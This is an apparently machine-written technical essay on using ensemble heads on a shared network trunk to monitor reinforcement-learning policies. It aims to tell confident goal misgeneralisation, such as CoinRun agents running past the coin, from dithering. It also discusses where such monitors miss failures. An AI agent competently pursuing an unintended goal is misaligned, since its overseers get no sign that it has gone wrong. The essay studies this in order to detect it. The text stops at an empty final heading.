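# Cheap ensemble heads for telling confident misgeneralisation from dithering in neural policies

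## Two ways a trained policy fails in an unfamiliar situation

An ensemble head is a group of small output networks that share one larger neural network. Each small network makes its own prediction from the same internal features, and the spread among the predictions gives an estimate of how uncertain the system is. Several complete networks would give a similar estimate but take several times the compute, because an ensemble head runs the large shared part only once. An ensemble head could be used to monitor a network that controls an agent and, when the agent starts to fail, to identify whether it is confidently misgeneralising or dithering.

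A neural policy is a network that controls an agent. It takes the agent's observation, such as video game pixels or a robot's camera image, and outputs an action or a probability for each available action. Most of the network is a trunk, a stack of layers that turns the observation into a list of numbers called features. A head is a small network at the end that turns those features into action probabilities. Often a second head on the same trunk predicts how much reward the agent can still expect.

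In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a rule that gives the agent points, called reward, for good outcomes. The agent tries things, and an algorithm adjusts its network to make the actions that led to reward more probable. This shapes behaviour only in the situations that training contains. If the agent meets different situations in use, researchers call the difference a distribution shift. After such a shift, a policy can go decisively for the wrong thing, or it can waver and make no progress.

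### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must clear obstacles and dodge enemies. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin at random places in new levels, the agents still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agents had learned to go right, because reaching the right-hand end had always earned the same points in training as reaching the coin.

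Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it somewhat less often than that, so saying it ignored the coin is slightly overstated. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost the same average reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, so the description is about right for their agent. The points both agents still collected came largely from bumping into the coin on the way to the wall.

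The original agents had two heads on one trunk, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The heads had learned different substitutes for the coin. The value head gave its highest estimates when the agent stood at the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the action head took the agent through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall. Two heads that read the same features can evidently diverge when the situation changes.

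Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as the case in which an agent earns little reward after a shift because it goes on acting capably but appears to maximise some other reward. Their formal version compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did in an episode. One explanation treats the policy as an agent with a goal, and averages over the possible reward functions R:

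p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

Here η_agt(R) is the weight that each reward function gets before anyone has looked at the behaviour. The rival explanation treats the policy as a device, a fixed rule from observations to actions with no aim behind it, and averages over the possible rules d:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new setting and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under a model that assumes a goal, p_agt(τ), than under one that assumes none, p_dev(τ). This definition is hard to apply because someone has to choose the weights and the sums soon become intractable. Langosco and colleagues computed it only in a small grid world. For CoinRun they counted outcomes instead. An agent that missed the coin but reached the end counted as misgeneralising, while one that died or got stuck counted as a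 capability failure, meaning it no longer did anything useful.

Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order it does not know at the start, and in training it can follow an expert partner that visits them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left the view alone but replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed this partner competently around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included its reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made its result worse.

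Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation is broader than Langosco and colleagues' because it applies to any learning system, with or without rewards. It is also stricter, because it requires that the model be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, where "able" provisionally means that a little further tuning would get it there. A network that acts purposefully but could not do the intended task would therefore be a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition and goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues'. The difference could matter for a policy whose trunk never learned to detect the thing it was supposed to seek. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a later formal definition that keeps what the two share, which is that the agent stays robustly capable after the shift and pursues the wrong goal. Confident misgeneralisation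 is a convenient name for cases where the agent pursues that goal competently and without hesitation.

The fix can be small when someone knows what to look for. In CoinRun, agents went for the coin much more reliably once just 2% of the training levels placed it randomly. Not every kind of variety works, however. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always against the wall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) likewise reports goal misgeneralisation in grid worlds under domain randomisation, the standard method of varying the training environment at random.

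### Wavering without getting anywhere

In research on action selection in animals and robots, "dithering" means unnecessary switching between closely matched options. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, say the usual protection against it is persistence, meaning that a selected action continues even when its support falls below the level it needed to be selected.

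Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, catalogues what happens to route-planning agents without that protection. An agent that faces two equally long corridors may keep turning from one to the other because something as small as a rounding error changes its choice each time it replans. It may also keep rewriting the first steps of its plan for no real gain, or keep planning without ever taking a step. In another example, an agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest cost gets stuck between two cells. From cell A, whose neighbours cost 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, it moves to the 0.3 cell, B. B's neighbours cost 0.4, 0.4 and, back at A, 0.1, so it returns to A and repeats the loop indefinitely. A small penalty for undoing the last move breaks the loop. These are conventional planners on small grids, and Howard argues largely from constructed examples, so the catalogue describes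 the behaviour well but doesn't show how often it occurs in neural policies.

A neural policy dithers when it keeps reversing its actions or plans, revisits earlier states, and makes no progress towards any goal. In CoinRun, for example, an agent might step towards a coin on its left, turn back towards the wall on its right, and keep moving between them until time runs out.

The lack of progress is essential, because each of the other signs also appears in agents that are doing well. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) describes an agent that plays the video game Pong well while its bat shakes up and down for no reason. Revisiting states can even be useful. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network trained on a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong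 push may be impossible to undo. The network often paces in a circle at the start of a level. The researchers could read the plan it was forming from its internal activations, and that plan changed 60% faster during the circles than at other times. The pacing gives the network more computing time before an irreversible move, so a detector that only counted repeated positions would raise a false alarm.

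"Dithering" also has an older, unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) use it for an agent in training that mostly takes the action it rates highest but occasionally takes a random one to explore. The designer adds that randomness deliberately and can switch it off, whereas dithering as a failure remains even when exploration is off.

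An agent that dithers may still be capable of the task, though its outcomes often look like a failure of capability. An agent that shuttles between two exits until time runs out may be able to reach either one and lack only a settled choice between them. It would still be recorded as "stuck", like an agent that pushes against a wall because it no longer recognises walls. The Sokoban work gives some support to the idea that a failing agent may be capable. Taufeeque and colleagues could lock the network into one of two equally valued plans by altering its activations, and forcing it to think for six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%, so it was already capable of solving some of the levels it had been losing. That network was not dithering in the sense defined here, so extending these results to a policy that wavers is an inference.

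Confidence and correctness can therefore vary independently. The CoinRun agent is right when the coin lies by the wall and wrong when it lies elsewhere, but it looks equally confident in both cases. Another agent might hesitate at every fork and still reach the coin.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, then placed them in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairings. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object on part of the data. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairings 89.73% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that agents simply become erratic outside their training. It is weaker evidence about hesitation, since an agent that picks one object 55 times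 and the other 45 has a predictable but weak preference. Brown and Young also recorded the episodes that ran out after 200 steps with neither object reached. These would include episodes where the agent dithered and episodes where it failed for other reasons.

The two failures call for different responses. A dithering agent may only need a rule that holds it to a choice for a few steps, or a person to choose for it. The same rule doesn't help an agent that is already pursuing the wrong goal. Somebody has to stop it or correct its goal, and its behaviour will show no hesitation to alert them.

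### Uncertainty and calibration

If behaviour gives no sign, the network's internal uncertainty may. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not having seen enough and which the right data would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world itself. If an enemy in a game turned left or right at random, no number of practice levels would let an agent predict its next turn.

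Uncertainty about whether the coin or the wall brings the points is epistemic, because the training levels fit both answers and a few levels with the coin elsewhere would settle it. But a single trained network may not show this uncertainty, since training produces just one of the answers that fit the data and the network acts on it. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the functions that do well on the training data, for instance with an ensemble, and deferring to a human wherever they disagree. They also note that a system that acts only on unanimous agreement may be too cautious to be useful, and that one that averages over the candidates depends heavily on how it weighted them beforehand.

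A policy's action probabilities are an unreliable guide to either sort of uncertainty. At a fork with two equally short routes, a policy may well put half its probability on each, though it has nothing left to learn and either choice is fine. Training can also reward spreading probability across actions. The Langosco agents received a small bonus for keeping their action probabilities from collapsing onto one action, which is a common way to encourage exploration. A probability of 0.95 on "right" therefore means that the agent will go right 95% of the time, not that going right has a 95% chance of being correct.

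A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so predictions made with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Calibration is always relative to a set of situations. Imagine a head that predicts, with 99% confidence, that running to the wall will collect the coin. On the training levels, it could be right 99 times in 100 and so be perfectly calibrated. If the coin is moved, the same head can still predict success with 99% confidence, but the agent will collect the coin only when it happens to be in the agent's path, so the confidence is no longer reliable. Even a calibrated confidence can be uninformative. A forecaster who always gives the average success rate is calibrated but can't tell which attempts are more likely to succeed.

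Monitoring a policy requires measurements that stay informative after the distribution shift and that differ between an agent heading consistently for the wrong place and one that cannot settle on a destination. A few heads on a shared trunk add little computation, but no study seems to have tested whether they can make exactly this distinction. The evidence therefore has to come from separate work on how such heads behave, on misgeneralising agents and on erratic agents.

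## How a cheap ensemble head is built and what it costs

Uncertainty estimates that need little computation are usually compared with the deep ensemble, a set of complete networks with the same architecture and training data but separate weights (the numbers adjusted during training). In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) start each network from different random weights, shuffle the training examples separately for each, and average the trained networks' probabilities. They recommend five networks by default, which takes five times the training, storage and computation of one, and an ensemble head avoids most of that extra work.

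### The algorithm

The idea of branching several outputs from one trunk goes back at least to TreeNets, which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, date to 2015. Write φ(x) for the features that the trunk computes from an observation x, and h_k for the k-th of K heads. Each head turns the same features into its own probability for every action a:

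p_k(a | x) = softmax(h_k(φ(x)))_a

Softmax is the standard function that turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. To build the ensemble head, a designer would:

1. Choose where to split the network. Everything before the split is the trunk, and each head is a copy of everything after it.
2. Give each head different random initial weights.
3. Optionally, give each head its own sample of the training data.
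4. Train the heads, either together with the trunk or on a frozen trunk, one whose weights no longer change.
5. At run time, compute φ(x) once, pass it to all K heads and compare their outputs.

Joint training lets the trunk learn features that suit every head, but the trunk also receives gradients from all K heads. Osband and colleagues (2016) found that in Bootstrapped DQN this effectively raised the trunk's learning rate and, in some games, made training settle too early on poor policies. Dividing the gradients by K gave the best final scores but slowed early learning.

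A frozen trunk avoids this problem. It also leaves an existing policy unchanged, which matters if the heads are meant to monitor that policy. But the heads can then use only the features that the original training produced, and sharing a trunk measurably worsens the uncertainty estimates.

### What makes the heads differ

An ensemble head is useless if all its heads compute the same function. Different initial weights prevent this only if training can end at different solutions, as it usually can when each head has one or two hidden layers. If each head is a single linear layer on a frozen trunk, training with the standard penalty on large weights has one best solution, and every head will usually approach it wherever it started. The design that takes the least compute could therefore amount to K copies of one head. For learners that lack randomness of their own, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues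 suggest training each one on a separate sample of the data.

The classic way to make such samples is the bootstrap. From N training examples, it draws N at random and allows repeats. The chance that a given example appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 0.632

so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their full networks worse, and they gave every network all the data instead. The loss may be smaller for heads, since the trunk still learns from everything. But resampling can't create a distinction that the data lack. No subset of the original CoinRun levels would separate the coin from the wall.

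Bootstrapped DQN can also make heads differ by training them on different episodes. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates how much reward will follow each action, with later rewards counting for less, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Osband and colleagues put ten heads on such a network and had the agent follow one randomly chosen head for each whole episode. The algorithm can train each head on a given episode with probability p. On Atari video games, p made so little difference that they set it to 1, so every head trained on every episode and there was no bootstrap.

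The ten heads still learned clearly different strategies. One likely reason is that each head computes its training targets partly from its own earlier estimates, so a small initial difference can grow. In a small curve-fitting test, where the targets were fixed, separate data samples were essential. Imitating a fixed set of demonstrations is more like the curve-fitting test, so the Atari result may not carry over to heads trained that way.

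Across 49 games, the ten-headed agent reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than an ordinary DQN, and its peak scores were roughly the same as the DQN's. These results measure how well the agent explored, and there is less evidence on uncertainty. In videos of play, Osband and colleagues saw all the heads agree at clearly crucial moments and differ at less important ones. If that holds generally, much of the disagreement a monitor detects would come from moments when the choice of action matters little.

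Random starting weights and data samples may not be enough where training gives every head the same answer. If an agent has never received a reward, all its heads may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places it has never been. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fix this by adding to each ensemble member a second network with random weights that never change:

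f_k(x) = g_k(x) + p_k(x)

Here g_k is the trainable part and p_k is the fixed part, called the prior function. Training adjusts g_k until the sum fits the data, so the members agree where there are data because each g_k has learned to cancel its own p_k. Far from the data, g_k has not been trained to cancel p_k, and the members disagree because their random prior functions differ. The method reproduces exact Bayesian inference for linear models with Gaussian noise, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for deep networks.

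They tested this on a grid of N by N cells. The agent drops one row per step, receives a small penalty for each move right, and gets a reward only if it moves right every time. Random exploration needs on the order of 2^N episodes to find that path. Of three kinds of 20-member ensemble, only the one with prior functions coped with the large grids, up to N = 60. It was also the only one to earn a positive reward in a task where the agent has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The ensemble members in these tests were separate networks. For the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers had the members share a trunk to save computation, and prior functions were again critical to exploration. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), which introduced a benchmark for uncertainty estimates, reports that adding prior functions was also crucial to improving on plain deep ensembles outside reinforcement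 learning.

Deep Sub-Ensembles are the simplest version of the frozen-trunk design. Valdenegro-Toro (2019), in *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification*, trains one complete network, freezes its trunk, and trains further heads one at a time from new random weights on the full dataset. The heads differ only because of their initial weights and the randomness of training, so they need some depth. His smallest heads on a simple digit classifier had two layers, and others included whole blocks of the original network.

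He also tested whether the ensemble could distinguish photographs of house numbers, which it had trained on, from pictures of animals and vehicles, which it had not. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the ensemble is more uncertain about a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than about a randomly chosen familiar one. With five members, the sub-ensemble scored 0.957 and the deep ensemble 0.986. With one member, when both are ordinary networks, the scores were 0.655 and 0.787, so some of the gap could come from a trunk that happened to be poor. Over ten runs, he found that trunks with higher error gave ensembles with higher error.

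An epinet replaces a fixed number of heads with one small network that can produce as many predictions as needed. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, write the combined output as

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z)

where μ is the original network, σ is the epinet and z is a list of random numbers. Each draw of z gives a different prediction, much as switching heads would. An ordinary ensemble head is the special case in which z just picks one of K heads. The epinet has a learnable part and a fixed random part, which does the same job as a prior function. Its training signal stops before it reaches the trunk, so a designer can attach one to a finished model.

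The researchers judge the epinet by joint predictions, meaning predictions of several answers at once. Suppose a network gives a drawing a 0.5 chance of the label "rabbit" and 0.5 of "duck", and then has to predict the labels that two people would choose. If people really are split, each of the four possible pairs has probability 0.25. If everyone would choose the same label and the network merely hasn't learned which, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" have probability 0.5 each and the mixed pairs have 0. An ordinary network multiplies its two separate predictions, so it always gives the first answer. An epinet can give the second if half the draws of z put all the probability on "rabbit" and half put it all on "duck":

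P(rabbit, rabbit) = ½ · (1 · 1) + ½ · (0 · 0) = 0.5

P(rabbit, duck) = ½ · (1 · 0) + ½ · (0 · 1) = 0

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a frozen image classifier with an epinet attached made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 complete networks, while using fewer weights than two of them. The accuracy of its single predictions barely changed. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports a similarly large advantage in joint predictions under distribution shift, also with little extra computation.

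Part of the epinet's lead over the 100 networks may come from its prior functions, which those networks lacked, rather than from its architecture. The ImageNet epinet also included small random networks that took the image itself as input. This could matter for a policy monitor, because a prior function that receives only the trunk's features can't respond to anything the trunk has discarded.

Masksembles get varied predictions from one network by switching off different units. Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, draw a small set of masks before training, each of which keeps some units in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Each training example passes through one randomly chosen mask, and at run time the network runs once per mask. A scale parameter S controls how much the masks overlap. On average, two masks share about 1/(2S − 1) of the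 units kept by at least one of them. At S = 1 the masks are identical and so are the predictions, at S = 2 the overlap is about a third, and at very large S the masks share almost no units, so the subnetworks behave like separate networks.

With masks throughout the network, Masksembles saves storage and training time but not run-time computation, since four masks require four passes. If only the head has masks, the trunk produces the same features every time and needs to run only once. Masksembles would then be an ensemble head in the sense used here, but Durasov and colleagues did not test that arrangement. They put masks before every layer of their smaller network and in the later stages of their larger one.

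### A worked example of the cost

An ensemble of K full networks has K(T + H) weights, where T is the number of weights in each trunk and H the number in each head. K heads on one shared trunk have T + KH. If the trunk has 10 million weights and each head has 100,000, five full networks have 50.5 million weights, while five heads on one trunk have 10.5 million. If each decision uses every weight once, in one multiplication and one addition, the full networks also need about 4.8 times as much computation per decision. Adding four heads to the original single-head policy increases both its weights and its computation by only about 4%.

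A common rule of thumb is that calculating the corrections during training takes twice as much compute as making the prediction, so each training example takes three times as much compute as a decision. The table gives all figures in millions.

| Design | Weights stored | Multiply-adds per decision | Multiply-adds per training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary policy | 10.1 | 10.1 | 30.3 |
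| Five heads, trained with the trunk | 10.5 | 10.5 | 31.5 |
| Four heads added to a finished policy | 10.5 | 10.5 | 1.2 extra |
| Five larger heads of 2 million weights each | 18.1 | 18.1 | 54.3 |
| Five full networks | 50.5 | 50.5 | 151.5 |

The figure of 1.2 million applies only if someone has already run the trunk over the training data and saved the features. Otherwise, the trunk runs again on every pass through the data, which adds 10 million operations per example. In the row with larger heads, the split comes earlier, so the trunk has 8.1 million weights. The heads can then differ more, but the saving over five full networks falls to a factor of about 2.8.

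Many real networks depart from this count because they use each weight more than once. A convolutional layer, the usual first stage for images, slides the same small filter across the whole picture. The trunk in Bootstrapped DQN has three such layers with about 78,000 weights in total, while each head has about 1.6 million. Ten heads on a shared trunk therefore need almost as much storage as ten separate networks. But each trunk weight is used in far more multiplications than each head weight, so sharing the trunk still removes about three-quarters of the multiplications. These storage and multiplication estimates follow from the published layer sizes, assuming the last filter moves one pixel at a time. In practice, Osband and colleagues measured a running time less than 20% longer than that of an ordinary DQN, presumably because the heads ran in parallel and much of the remaining work stayed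 the same.

Valdenegro-Toro reports speedups of 1.5 to 2.5 times over a deep ensemble for one image classifier and 5 to 15 times for another. These are ratios of arithmetic operations, and he left timing on real hardware to future work. The largest ensembles had 15 members, so 15 is the maximum possible speedup and means that the heads add almost no computation.

On a small image dataset, Durasov and colleagues used Masksembles to match the accuracy and calibration of an ensemble of four full networks. Their model was 2.3 times the size of one network and trained in 16 minutes instead of 40. On ImageNet, they kept the model at its original size and trained it in 55 to 70 hours, compared with 200 for the ensemble. Its calibration was close to the ensemble's, but its accuracy was 70% to 72%, compared with 74%.

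### Recent comparisons with full ensembles

Most of these results are between five and ten years old, but the ranking has held up. Gillis and Trappenberg, who survey methods for classification, conclude that ensembles of separately trained full networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates. They explain that full networks can fit the data in quite different ways, and so differ more than variants of a single solution do. Their ratings are qualitative summaries of earlier studies, so they do not measure how much a particular policy would lose by using five heads instead of five networks.

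The survey also covers methods that need less compute than an ensemble. They use a single network and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg place several of these methods in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A monitor that only had to detect new situations might therefore not need an ensemble head. The case for using several heads is that they make separate predictions about which action to take.

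*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package with a benchmark, provides a newer measurement of how much a full ensemble helps. In its tests on a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, a single network was highly competitive with more elaborate methods at withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong on ordinary test images, but deep ensembles clearly beat it at recognising images from quite different collections. The advantage appeared under distribution shift, where a policy monitor would need it. But a photograph of an unfamiliar texture differs from the training images in almost every respect, while a CoinRun level with a moved coin contains only familiar objects.

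*HumanoidNDM* (2026) still uses a shared trunk. It describes a model for humanoid robots in which several heads share one Transformer, and each head trains on a different random subset of the same batch of data. The stated reason for sharing is to avoid the overhead of training separate models. The heads predict the robot's next physical state, so their disagreement is about what will happen after an action, not whether the action is a good one.

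### What the heads learn to predict

Disagreement between heads is always about the quantity they trained on. For a policy monitor, there are three obvious candidates.

The heads can learn from demonstrations, with each head adjusting its weights to make the demonstrator's recorded actions more probable. Disagreement between the heads then means that the recordings don't determine what the demonstrator would do in the current situation. If the demonstrator was trying to do the right thing, disagreement also roughly indicates uncertainty about which action is right. This method requires a record of good behaviour, which an agent trained only on reward may not have.

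Heads can also learn returns, the total reward that follows an action, as in Bootstrapped DQN. After an action a in state s that earns reward r and leads to state s′, head k trains towards the target

y_k = r + γ · max_a′ Q_k(s′, a′)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards and Q_k is a slightly older copy of the head's own estimate. It matters that each head has its own target. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer give the example of a state that always leads to a second state without any reward on the way. If the second state's value is uncertain, the first state's value must be equally uncertain. Yet an estimate that minimises squared error against independent guesses of the second value settles on their average, with no uncertainty left. The same would happen to heads that all trained on one averaged target. With separate targets, a head that is optimistic about the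 second state is also optimistic about the first, so the disagreement travels back to the point where the agent still has a choice.

The training data also depend on which policy collected them. In Bootstrapped DQN, the heads take turns controlling the agent, so the data include the results of many strategies. Return heads added to a finished policy are trained mainly on the actions that policy took. They have little or no data on the actions it avoided, so their estimates for those actions may differ from one another even on familiar levels.

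The easiest targets to obtain are the finished policy's own outputs. The designer runs the policy π on any collection of observations and trains each head to reproduce its action probabilities by minimising

L_k(x) = −Σ_a π(a | x) · log p_k(a | x)

Training heads to copy the policy needs no demonstrations or rewards. But these heads measure uncertainty about what the policy will do and give no direct information about what it should do. This follows from the training objective and is not an experimental result. For example, heads that copy the CoinRun policy perfectly will all predict going right, even when the coin is to the left.

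There is also little need to estimate what the policy will do, since a monitor with access to the trunk can usually read the policy's probabilities directly. Copying heads could still be useful for detecting novelty. They learned to match the policy only on their training observations, so when they disagree, the current observation probably differs from those in a way that shows up in the trunk's features. An operator could use this disagreement to recognise a new situation, but not to determine whether the policy is pursuing the wrong goal.

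## Turning the heads' outputs into two measures of uncertainty

Each head in the ensemble gives its own probability for each action, and averaging these probabilities loses information a monitor needs. If the average is 0.5 for "left" and 0.5 for "right", every head may give both actions about 0.5, or half the heads may put nearly all their probability on left and the other half on right. A monitor can distinguish these cases by measuring within-head uncertainty and disagreement separately. Within-head uncertainty is how evenly each head spreads its probability across the actions, averaged over the heads. Disagreement is how much the heads' probabilities differ from one another.

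### Deriving the two measures

Both come from entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For action probabilities p(a), the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ_a p(a) · log₂ p(a)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is 0 bits when one action has probability 1, and 1 bit when two actions each have probability 1/2.

Write p_k(a) for the probability that head k gives to action a in the current situation, and p̄(a) for the average over all K heads. Substituting the definition of the average into the entropy gives

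H(p̄) = −(1/K) Σ_k Σ_a p_k(a) · log₂ p̄(a)

Since log₂ p̄(a) equals log₂ p_k(a) − log₂(p_k(a)/p̄(a)), the sum splits in two:

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k) + (1/K) Σ_k Σ_a p_k(a) · log₂(p_k(a)/p̄(a))

The term (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k) is the within-head uncertainty. The remaining term is the disagreement, technically called mutual information. It is zero when all the heads give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. If you pick a head at random and draw an action from its probabilities, the mutual information is how much knowing the head reduces uncertainty about the action, on average. It can't exceed log₂ of the number of heads or of the number of actions, whichever is smaller, so with two actions it is at most 1 bit.

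Most researchers call the within-head term aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this decomposition is standard for choosing which examples to label next, deciding when a model should withhold a prediction, and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Researchers dispute whether the two terms deserve those names, so "within-head term" and "mutual information" are safer.

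A robot's policy may output a number, such as a steering angle, instead of choosing from a list. If head k predicts an angle with mean μ_k and variance σ_k², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the corresponding split is

Total variance = (1/K) Σ_k σ_k² + (1/K) Σ_k (μ_k − μ̄)²

Suppose two heads predict steering 20 degrees left and two predict steering 20 degrees right, each with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The within-head part is 9 and the disagreement is 400, in squared degrees. The average action is straight ahead, which none of the heads predicts.

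The variance version compares only the heads' means. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that mutual information also detects differences in the shape of the predictions. For example, if one head puts all its probability on going straight and another splits its probability equally between 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right, both means are zero degrees, so the variance between them is zero even though the heads predict different angles. Mutual information would be positive here, but for continuous actions it seldom has a simple formula and usually has to be estimated.

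### Four cases with two actions

Take four heads and an agent that can only go left or right. The table gives all uncertainties in bits.

| Probability of "right" from each head | Entropy of the average | Within-head uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

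A head that gives one action a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05 has an entropy of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.29 bits, whichever action gets the 0.95. If two such heads give 0.95 to right and two give 0.95 to left, their average is 0.5 for each action, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The disagreement is therefore 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

If all four heads give 0.95 to "right", an agent that follows them goes right on about 19 steps out of 20. On the original CoinRun levels, this is competent play. If someone moves the coin to the left and the heads still give 0.95 to "right", the same behaviour is confident misgeneralisation. Both measures depend only on the heads' probabilities, so they are the same in the two situations, and no threshold on either measure could separate them. The ensemble can reveal this failure only if the shift makes the heads diverge, and heads that share a trunk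 may well make the same mistake together.

If all four heads give 0.5 to each action, disagreement is again zero, but an agent that draws a new action at every step will wander. In a long corridor, 100 such steps typically leave it only about 10 cells from where it started. A monitor that tracked only disagreement would miss this dithering.

When two heads strongly prefer right and two strongly prefer left, the behaviour depends on how the agent uses them. An agent that follows one head for a whole episode, as in Bootstrapped DQN, walks to one end of the corridor. An agent that samples from the average at every step wanders like the agent with four undecided heads. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues more generally that how uncertainty is split depends on what will be deployed. Disagreement is a separate term if a single member will be deployed and nobody knows which is best, but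 it becomes part of the model's entropy if the whole ensemble will act as one model.

High disagreement among heads that only monitor a policy doesn't by itself mean the policy is dithering, because those heads don't choose its actions. Their disagreement may show that training didn't settle which choice was right, but the policy might still be heading decisively for one end.

The heads that give 0.8 and 0.2 again have the same average, but most of the uncertainty is now within each head, because each favours one action only weakly. The disagreement falls from 0.71 to 0.28 bits even though the heads still split two against two, because mutual information depends on how much probability each head gives its favoured action as well as which action that is.

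With only four heads, one badly trained head could also set off an alarm by itself. If three heads give 0.95 to "right" and the fourth gives 0.05, the disagreement is 0.56 bits, nearly four-fifths of its value for the even split.

### When several actions are equally good

Indecision between two equally short routes is harmless, but either measure can raise a false alarm over it. The tie shows up as within-head uncertainty if every head learns to give each route a probability of 0.5, or as disagreement between heads if they arbitrarily settle on different routes.

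In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) studied this problem on a 10 by 10 grid. They trained an ensemble of complete agents, each for a million steps, to reach a goal among ten randomly placed obstacles. They then added an obstacle of a kind the agents had never seen, and tried to detect when an agent was in danger of hitting it.

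Their measure uses only each agent's preferred action. They count the votes for each of the four directions and take the variance of the counts. If eight agents all vote to go up, the counts are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and their variance is 12. If the agents split evenly between two directions, the variance is 4, and if each direction gets two votes, it is 0, so low variance means high uncertainty. On a grid with only familiar obstacles, this measure still indicated uncertainty along the diagonals from the goal. There, going up or down first is as short as going across first, and the agents split their votes.

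To remove these false alarms, the researchers compare each scene with the nearest familiar one. They replace the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar obstacle or an empty cell, recalculate the uncertainty, and subtract the result from the original value. Uncertainty due to a tie appears in both scenes and cancels, so the remainder should come from the unfamiliar obstacle.

They then went through every position of the agent and the new obstacle. They counted a miss when the agent would have hit the obstacle and got no warning, and assumed that an agent with a warning would go around it. The average probability of a miss was 4.2% with no monitor, 0.39% with the plain ensemble and 0.25% with the subtraction. The two monitors had nearly equal false alarm rates, 11.5% and 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the plain ensemble, and the subtraction reduced misses by a further factor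 of about 1.6 (the paper's text gives 1.75, which doesn't match its figures).

The method also requires someone to know which object is unfamiliar and supply a familiar replacement, and an operator who knew that much might not need an uncertainty estimate. Nor would the method help with the moved coin. The nearest familiar scene would be the same level with the coin back at the wall, and heads that ignore the coin would vote the same way in both scenes, so subtracting one result from the other would leave nothing to detect.

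Heads that predict returns offer another way to recognise a tie. Suppose one head estimates 0.91 for going up and 0.90 for going across, while another estimates 0.89 and 0.90. Their top-ranked actions differ, but both heads predict that the choice barely affects the return. A monitor could ignore disagreement about the action whenever each head predicts nearly equal returns for the candidate actions. Eilers and colleagues did not test this, and it relies on return estimates that may themselves be wrong after a shift. CoinRun's value head, for example, gave its highest estimates at the wall, so it would have been a poor guide to whether missing the coin mattered.

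### Objections to the entropy decomposition

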